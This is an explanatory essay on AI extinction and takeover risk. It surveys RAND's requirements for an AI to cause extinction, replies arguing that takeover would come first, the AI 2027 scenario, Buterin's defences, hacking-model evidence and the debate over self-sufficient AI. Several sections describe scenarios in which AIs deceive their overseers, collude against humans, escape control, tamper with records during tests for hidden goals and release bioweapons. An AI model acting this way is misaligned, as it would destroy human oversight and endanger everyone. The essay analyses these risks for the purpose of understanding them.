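- **The objective.** The AI would have to aim at extinction, because each route requires difficult, deliberate steps that nobody would complete by accident.
- **Control of physical systems.** It would need access to the machinery behind the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories.
- **Persuasion and concealment.** It would have to get people to help and hide what it was doing until it had succeeded.
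- **Carrying on without people.** It would have to keep working as society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that the plan would fail if any of these was missing. For example, an AI that couldn't keep running without people might cause a terrible pandemic but would lose its electricity before it had killed everyone. This applies even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, because it would still need to keep running to complete the plan.

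Three of the requirements correspond to kinds of friction. Controlling physical systems and carrying on without people concern dependence, while the third, persuasion and concealment, concerns both dependence and exposure. The first requirement on the list, that the AI must try to kill everyone, is different because it depends on what the AI wants. The team included it even though they had decided not to ask whether an AI would try.

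The team's analysis of the separate routes also doesn't fully support the claim that every plan needs all four. In The Sociable's summary, the minimum requirements for the climate route are large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective, but not surviving without people. The requirements for the disease route do include surviving without people, but capable robots could replace human help. So the four are better understood as obstacles found across all the routes than as proven requirements for every possible plan.

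Vermeer did not find the list reassuring in the long run, because he thought someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to. Companies were already trying to make AI more autonomous, and researchers had observed AI systems scheming and deceiving people.

### The reply that takeover comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns about dangers to humanity, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asked why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. It mainly objected that RAND had left out takeover, arguing that those who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone in the territory they want.

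The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The attack killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.013% of the country's nine million, compared with the 99.99994% in the last row of the table above. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period. The AI might also need little violence to take control, because it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media or steal money and hire them.

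The comparison is right about how few people a conqueror needs to kill, but it makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, and the Dutch government escaped to London and kept fighting. Britain did not surrender even though German bombing killed more than 40,000 of its civilians in 1940 and 1941, about seven times as many per head as the Dutch lost in Rotterdam. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, roughly 14% of its population, and still won the war.

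People surrender when they think they can't win, and no fixed number of deaths makes them think so. The Dutch faced an invading army, and an AI would need some equivalent, such as weapons, robots or control of the institutions people depend on. Acquiring these would involve the same friction as the earlier steps.

Still, taking over first changes each of RAND's requirements.

| Requirement | Killing everyone directly | Taking over first |
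|---|---|---|
| The objective | The AI must aim at extinction | It needs only a reason to want power |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to reach the whole species | Enough to defeat or deter those who resist |
| Persuasion and concealment | It must hide until nobody can stop the attack | It can stop hiding once nobody can remove it |
| Carrying on without people | Essential soon after the attack begins | It can keep people working while it builds replacements |

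Isolated communities are a major obstacle to extinction, but they hardly matter for takeover, because a few thousand people on remote islands couldn't stop an AI that controlled the world's armies, factories and computers.

### The argument in the comments

One LessWrong reader said the Observatory's post should have given a concrete example, and JanJoar made the same complaint in more detail. JanJoar argued that even a very clever rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so the natural first step in refuting RAND would be to name a strategy that works. JanJoar also thought the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of causing extinction, and losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. But JanJoar agreed with the Observatory that RAND had probably overestimated how much robots would have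 to improve before an AI could use them in a biological attack.

The post's author answered that control does make killing easier. A ruler can order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext, as many genocides have shown. An AI in control would also be in "no hurry", because it could have billions of years to carry out its plan.

JanJoar is right that this does not refute RAND's calculation. Twelve thousand warheads destroy the same area whoever controls them. But the author is right that RAND assumes a world that resists. An attacker doesn't need concealment once nobody is left to report to, and isolation won't protect people if it can keep searching for decades.

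The argument about unlimited time also depends on the AI keeping control. If an AI in control had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, the total chance would pass 50% after about 700 years. But if people also had a 0.1% chance each year of regaining control, that would be as likely to come first as extinction. The author expected loss of control to be permanent, which is plausible for a superintelligence with its own robots but much less so for an AI that still depends on human workers.

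### Extinction as a side effect

Another objection to RAND's claim that extinction requires the objective of causing it is that people could die from something an AI did for other reasons. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort futures in which all or almost all humans are killed into five classes. Four involve intent to kill by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, and the fifth covers killings that nobody intended.

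Their story for the fifth class begins with helpful robots that become friends, workers and eventually legal persons. By 2030 robots do almost all the work, buy most of the products and hold most of the votes. Solar panels and other equipment for machines become more profitable than farms, so food runs short. A few people fight back and the robots kill them, but most of the rest starve or die of pollution.

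This story doesn't fully meet RAND's standard, because most of the remaining people die but some isolated communities that grow or catch their own food might survive. Vermeer's statement that nothing could happen by accident was also about the team's own three scenarios. But the story shows that three kinds of deliberate attack aren't enough to support a general rule about extinction. As in the Observatory's reply, people lose economic and political power before they lose their food.

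*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on the AI-risk website AISafety.info, applies the same idea to isolated survivors. It responds to participants in a forecasting tournament who argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult. A nuclear strike or a pandemic eventually ends, but an industrial economy run by a superintelligence could keep growing until it had covered the Earth in machinery or made it too hot for life. Survivors could then die even if the AI never looked for them.

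That would happen only if the AI didn't care enough about people to leave them somewhere to live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and would use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough, unless the AI was very impatient or racing against other AIs.

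Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of literal extinction, and that on average about half of the people now living would die. He attributed about 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion and only about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people. By these estimates, an AI with the objective RAND requires would be one of the less likely causes of extinction.

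Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and very speculative. The result depends heavily on whether an AI would care about people even a little. One reader thought the chance of that was no more than 10 to 15%, whereas Greenblatt had put the chance of at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objected that people would fight back instead of letting the AI's industry kill them, so he expected either relatively few deaths or extinction.

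### What the study says about losing control

RAND's conclusion about extinction doesn't settle how likely an AI is to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation because people are scattered and can adapt, and that disempowerment needs a different one because people could remain alive and even prosperous. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared advanced AI with earlier events that might resemble it, and estimated that AI control of the world was far more likely than human extinction.

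Surveys often combine extinction with disempowerment. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a large survey of AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The models' median answer was 10%. Neither their answers nor the researchers' can test RAND's conclusion, because someone who expects takeover without extinction would give the same high number as someone who expects both. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the same ambiguity in "p(doom)", the popular term for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

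Some researchers have estimated the chance of extinction alone. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without giving a date. RAND's calculations give reason to ask how AI would cause extinction, but they can't refute an estimate that assumes AI would take over first.

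RAND has also studied loss of control separately, with more worrying results. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. A week into the crisis, they learned that the attackers were AI agents spreading through computer networks around the world. Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

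The exercise is weak evidence that such an attack could happen, because its designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread. But it shows that people who worry little about extinction may still expect to be badly prepared for a rogue AI. Later that year RAND published Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which considers options as extreme as shutting down the internet.

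The distinction also matters for policy. Vermeer argued in his essay against shutting down AI development, because people want its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make RAND's routes harder for any attacker, human or AI. But they would do little to stop an AI that gained power by running factories and advising governments, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Whether to slow AI down therefore also depends on how likely a takeover is, which the extinction study did not try to estimate.

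## Facing defenders who also have AI: the ending of AI 2027

In the lethal ending of *AI 2027*, hardly anyone is still trying to defend humanity. After the industrial build-up of 2028, the United States and China have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, realises that Agent-5 is deceiving the Americans, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place, but it warns nobody. The two AIs want different things, but they agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. No rival can challenge Consensus-1, which serves a compromise between the two AIs, although governments believe it will serve both countries.

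Consensus-1 then waits, because more power makes its success more certain. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous income, and their trust grows. In early 2030 it gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and after about three months it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. These silently infect almost everyone, and then a chemical spray activates them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines, the kind of isolated people RAND thought a disease would miss.

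### The defences Buterin expects

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the scenario's ending and leaves aside whether AI will progress as fast as it predicts. He mainly objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The scenario also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that such medicine would make it much harder to kill humanity with a plague.

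He begins with technology already in development. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air, sensors could tell people within hours that they are infected, and new treatments could strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in total, which he rounds to "perhaps 10-20x". He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that holds only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others and the outbreak would keep growing.

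Coverage is a bigger problem. Suppose the measures cut transmission 18-fold where people have installed them and do nothing elsewhere. If they cover a share f of the places and contacts through which the disease spreads, each case infects

R = R₀ × (f/18 + 1 − f)

other people, where R₀ is the number without any protection. The outbreak shrinks only if R is below 1. For a disease with an R₀ of 3, the measures must cover about 71% of transmission, and for one with an R₀ of 15, about 99%. A weapon designed to spread quietly would also undermine the sensors. Buterin's answer is equipment that reads genetic material in the environment and picks out viruses nobody has seen before.

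He suggests that by 2030 people might even wear devices that make and inject treatments on the spot. He admits that his arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules), but he doubts that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

Sensors and filters are of little use if the attacker can switch them off, so Buterin also considers cyberattacks. He expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with good enough AI could find the serious flaws in a program before releasing it. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the usual expert view, and that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs in the short term. But if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he argues, superintelligence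 is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but in the scenario those copies work for the attacker.

An AI could also persuade people that they need no defences. Buterin wants less centralised media, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to them, to check what a more persuasive AI says. That might help, since AIs in persuasion experiments have beaten people largely by supplying more material than people could. But Kokotajlo and colleagues note in *AI 2027* that their story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, most of Agent-5's advice is excellent, so a tool that looks for manipulation might find little.

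Buterin makes several concessions about timing. He agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, and he calls universal adoption of personal AI defences very difficult on the scenario's schedule. He suggests protecting politicians, officials and key programmers first. For physical defences, he replies that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. His plan also has three preconditions:

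- local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security;
- Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking;
- it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin thinks the defences don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. But deterrence lasts only if waiting doesn't favour the attacker. Consensus-1 owns the growing part of the economy, so it could postpone an attack until the defences were obsolete.

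### Humans advised by the second-best AI

Timothy B. Lee made a similar argument in Understanding AI. A person who runs a copy of the best chess program and plays its moves will do about as well as the program. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and he expects rival companies to match it within months. People could also retrain copies of a rogue AI to help them, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans "advised by the second-best AI".

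For this to work, the rival models must be close in ability, they must not collude, and their users must have good reason to trust them. In *AI 2027*, all three conditions fail.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a friendly AI could foil any particular attack if it were nearly as good as the attacker. He feared that an AI six months behind would lose, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. By September 2027 in the scenario, AI systems are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a three-month lag equals about 13 years of progress at the old speed. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander imagines that China might consider attacking American data centres if it were three months behind in the race to superintelligence.

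Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seems fine if it takes years to build the physical means for a takeover. This is one of the best uses of the friction argument, because a leading AI that has to wait for factories gives the second-best AI time to catch up in intelligence. But the leader also gets more factories while it waits, so the lag is harmless only if the leader can't use its early advantage to cut its rivals off from money, chips or political support. Kokotajlo expected the leader to do that by driving rival companies out of business or merging with them.

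Collusion is harder to rule out. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with humans and inform on the rest. People could offer it a reward through courts and contracts, while AIs planning a coup would have to rely on the promises of other lawbreakers. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was being truthful. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, added that even if there were hundreds of companies, they would train their models with similar methods and data, so the models might all go wrong in similar ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two different models and cooperated, but both models came from OpenAI and the agents were after test scores.

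Even an honest rival AI would have to convince its users. Kokotajlo thought American leaders would not trust a Chinese AI to check Agent-5's advice, and that they shouldn't. He also guessed that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, which would put the most careful company outside his own limit.

### If the attacker builds the defences

Demski's main objection to Buterin was that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people would ask that coalition for their defences. The coalition could fail to invent the defences that mattered, or supply poor versions of them. Another commenter imagined an AI selling filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to use.

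Davidson thought people might catch this by having human experts list the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many defensive projects generously and neglect only those that would stop it. Experts rarely agree on priorities, so few people would treat the omission as proof of treachery. The check is still worth making, since it takes little effort and the AI can't be sure which omissions people will notice.

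Attackers also choose when, where and how to strike, while defenders have to prepare for everything. And defences can go unbuilt even when the technology for them exists. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other chatbots had encouraged. His example is about motivation more than ability, since companies may not build a defence until somebody pays for it.

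Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism. He suspected that a real takeover would look more like a messy war than the clean victory in *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues had kept simple to save words. He agreed that more time would help defenders and that building a single dominant AI is dangerous. But he thought surviving the first strike would not be enough. France, for example, might protect its electricity grid from hackers and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

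He also challenged Buterin to write a scenario in which the defence works. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) later described a related case in which two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, builds a trustworthy AI called Elara-3. The misaligned Agent-4 escapes, allies itself with the leading Chinese AI and gains influence over the weapons of several countries. The two AIs estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and waiting would lower it because Elara-3 has more computing power. They settle for three-quarters of outer space and leave Earth alone.

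Here a close rival does deter an attack, much as Buterin hoped, but only because Elara-3 turns out to be trustworthy and the American government backs it. When the two sides' AIs test each other for hidden goals, Agent-4 tampers with its records and the human experts can't reach a clear verdict. The scenario's main author says he is more optimistic than his colleagues about making AI trustworthy.

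### A head start for defenders: Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity offers a partial test, because attackers and defenders already use AI against each other. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model at the time. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it performed significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave defenders access first through Project Glasswing, a programme that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as limited to a few major technology companies.

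Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) at turning known flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than from the model being better at it.

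Mythos Preview's results on the software library curl give some support to Buterin's long-run view. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. We would expect this if defenders can eventually find nearly all the bugs in a program, although few programs get so much attention.

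The condition that rivals be close in ability held in the spring of 2026, at least for hacking and at the current pace of progress. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend and roughly four months of progress behind Mythos Preview. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests in which a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, did as well as Mythos.

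For the same reason, the defenders' head start was short. By late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning about faster and larger attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking AI out of the wrong hands. Glasswing also relied on the leading AI to help the defenders. If that AI were the attacker, as in *AI 2027*, such a programme would give it access to the systems it was trying to break into.

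### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them and told the PHP Foundation, which released emergency fixes on October 21.

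*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, before the patches came out, and reports mass activity soon after their release. A day after the release, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in despite millions of attempts, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a similar situation over the following days.

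The emergency fixes came before any reported mass break-in, but the defenders did not win outright. By October 28, attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and a network linked to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). A week later, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new attack that was severely damaging servers. The defenders had also been lucky. In late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed out that the flaws were very hard to exploit, that the public attack programs didn't seem to work, and that the two firms with working versions had kept them private. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

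Defenders fared worse in other cases from the same year. Attackers were trying to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, about 64 days before anyone published a warning or a fix, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers began using a flaw in the website software WordPress about 90 minutes after its developers released the fix. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders have to install it before attackers can use the flaw against them.

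Friction slowed the defenders in that race. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Some Japanese banks went offline, which kept attackers out but also stopped the banks' own service. PHP also runs inside old routers and office equipment that nobody updates regularly.

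### From patches to air filters

The main advantage of a software patch is that one team can write it and millions of computers can copy it the same day. Physical defences lack this advantage, because somebody has to make each air filter and put it in a building. In 2024 the US government gave most water suppliers ten years to replace up to nine million lead pipes, although the danger and the remedy were well known. Defences that can be shipped to people spread faster. Health services gave more than eight billion doses of Covid vaccine in about a year. By that measure, Buterin's medicines could arrive much sooner than his ventilation systems.

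The comparison with software is too pessimistic in one respect. A patch usually closes one flaw, while a good filter removes many kinds of airborne germ, including ones not yet designed. A society that had installed filters over 20 years would not have to hurry when a new threat appeared. Physical attackers also face friction, since they have to make and distribute a weapon, while a hacker can make millions of attempts in a day. But people can restore a hacked website from a backup, and they have no such remedy after a successful plague.

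Buterin expects the second-best AI to complete the installation by 2030 because robots could speed it up. But from 2028 the robots in *AI 2027* work under Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and later under Consensus-1. Defenders would need either robots of their own or equipment that people had installed before the build-up began.

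## Surviving without people: the dispute over self-sufficient AI

An AI that had killed or defeated its human opponents would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which people supply today. *Contra EY* illustrates this problem with the example of a pencil, taken from *I, Pencil*, a 1958 pamphlet in which the American writer Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make one. The wood requires loggers, saws, trucks, railways and a mill with electricity. The graphite comes by ship from Sri Lanka and the rubber from Indonesia, while the lacquer requires castor beans and the metal band requires mines. According to *Contra EY*, this supply chain employs tens of millions of people.

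Computers are far harder to make than pencils. An AI that killed everyone before its own machines could do all this work would soon stop running. If the attack only partly succeeded, the survivors would destroy every computer that could run it. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI with long-term goals would first take control of the supply chains, and estimates that this would take at least 30 years. If human-level AI arrives around 2040, as the essay assumes, the attack would come in the 2070s at the earliest.

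The number of people involved in making a pencil, tens of millions, reflects the variety of the work rather than the amount. A sailor on the graphite ship, for example, spends far less than a second on any one pencil. An AI would therefore have to do at least a little of every job, but it would not need tens of millions of full-time replacements. A commenter on the essay added that making a handful of pencils is much easier than setting up the industry that makes them by the billion. An AI could also use existing stocks for a while.

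The pencil argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. But as RAND pointed out, even that AI would have to keep running long enough to kill the last survivors.

### What the machines would have to do

The term "self-sufficient AI" comes from Ajeya Cotra, who defined it in January 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter about the future of AI. It covers the AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely without people. Cotra wanted a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which is so vague that people argue about whether it already exists.

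| Type of work | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Maintenance and repair | Power stations and grids, the buildings that house the chips, and the robots themselves |
| Mining | Very pure quartz and other raw materials |
| Manufacturing | Silicon wafers, chips, robots, buildings and new sources of power |
| Adaptation | Finding new materials and energy sources as old ones run out, coping with heat and pollution from its own industry, and preparing for solar storms |

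The AIs could at first make more copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently. Once they ran out of efficiency gains, they would need more hardware.

Chip production depends on a lot of ordinary repair work. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, the mines closed for at least two weeks while crews restored roads and electricity. Chipmakers had enough stock to continue production. A self-sufficient AI would also need stocks, as well as robots that could do these repairs.

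Cotra's definition requires AI systems to do the necessary work, not just be able to do it. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, even if it had the skill to do the same work with robots. Once AI systems have the skill, she thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and already trying to automate itself.

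She also notes that AIs could take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Kings, for example, ruled the farmers they depended on. AIs' dependence on people therefore protects people from extinction much better than from takeover.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation in an industry:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
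- **Parity:** removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

AI has reached supremacy in chess, because a human partner only hinders a chess program. In every major industry, Cotra writes, removing people would still stop all output. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve. Self-sufficient AI roughly means adequacy, the ability to keep operating without people, in all the industries that AI depends on.

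Cotra thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy. She expects it to go from adequacy to parity in about two years, and to reach supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need, so the remaining work would mostly be building robots and putting them in enough workplaces. But Forethought expects that it will take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after somebody develops a perfect one.

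### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated the question in *Asterisk* in 2026, with Clara Collier as moderator. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree much less about intelligence. Before the debate, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years. He expects the delay to come from the physical world, so their dispute is one of the clearest tests of the friction argument.

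Humanoid robots already exist, but they are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is poor software, as it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far behind the human body.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to have a person control the robot remotely, so that human intelligence replaces its software. Students have built two-armed robots with simple grippers for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person controls them. Better software would therefore make even crude bodies more useful. But companies rarely hire people to operate robots from home, though many people would gladly do it for low wages. This suggests that the bodies are still too slow, fragile or expensive for most jobs. The test slightly understates what the bodies can do, because a remote operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

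Lee's main example of a physical limit is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. As he understands it, dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is "just physics", but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Collier mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record the touch data they would need for training.

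One reply is that robots might manage with different senses, as self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with radar and lasers. Another is that bad hands might be good enough. Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks with poor hands if people redesigned the world's machines, for example by giving them bigger knobs. That would be easy in a new factory but much harder in old ones. Cotra asked whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as production grows.

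Lee also raised the possibility that machines made of steel and plastic will never match some abilities of living bodies. A worn motor can't heal itself the way a cut finger does. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

Cotra replied that AI might use biology too. Superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can rule this out. Lee agreed that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way, but thought it might take decades. This route raises the same dispute as nanomachines, so anyone who doubts that technology should give the route less weight than Cotra does.

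### Breakdowns

In Lee's example, a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, no company will find it worth using.

Cotra asked whether they could extrapolate from steady growth in production if everybody agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but he didn't think anyone could predict reliability that way. Ten years earlier, Waymo's self-driving software had already handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to say how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

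A robot too unreliable for a business might still keep an AI running. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, including the labour of making the spare parts. Repairs then take a tenth of all robot work, which an AI with no human workers left could tolerate. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the robots could not keep themselves running. Lee similarly conceded that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage with ones that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them.

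### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee's pessimism comes largely from his reporting. Around 2020, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, but he suspected that maintenance took too much human labour and profits were too thin.

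News about Starship since then mostly supports him. King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that the company had been delivering on more than 60 campuses but is now moving its 1,200 robots to cities. Starship Technologies (2026) describes this as a shift towards supermarkets and hot food. Тітаренко reports in *Повстання проти машин* that Starship suspended deliveries in Sheffield, England, because of vandalism and residents' worries about privacy and jobs.

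Waymo's recent growth is harder for Lee to explain away. It opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a record for the state, though it now drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

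Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October, less than a third of the number of yellow-taxi licences in New York City. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet every six months. At that pace, it would reach a million cars in late 2030. If Waymo carries out its plan, the years of slow growth that Lee describes may be a poor guide to how fast a technology spreads once it becomes reliable.

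Both companies also deal with problems that an AI supply chain might avoid. Waymo has to satisfy passengers, city governments and other drivers, while a chip factory only has to satisfy its owner and its customers. If an AI had killed everyone, nobody could vandalise its robots, but it would still face such opposition in the years when it needed people to let it automate the economy.

### The knowledge in a chip factory

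Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Workers throughout the economy have similar knowledge of their own jobs.

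Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Trial and error would again face the experimental delay, since a chip takes months to pass through a factory. An AI that changed one setting and waited for finished chips could learn from only a few attempts a year. To learn faster, it would have to run many variations at once and test the chips at intermediate stages, as engineers do now.

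The first reply depends on whether automating chip factories is worthwhile. Collier thought the incentive was obvious, because chips are scarce and new factories in the United States struggle to find trained workers. Lee was less sure. He said chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and the remaining workers handle unusual problems. Replacing them would save their salaries but might not make the factory much faster. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

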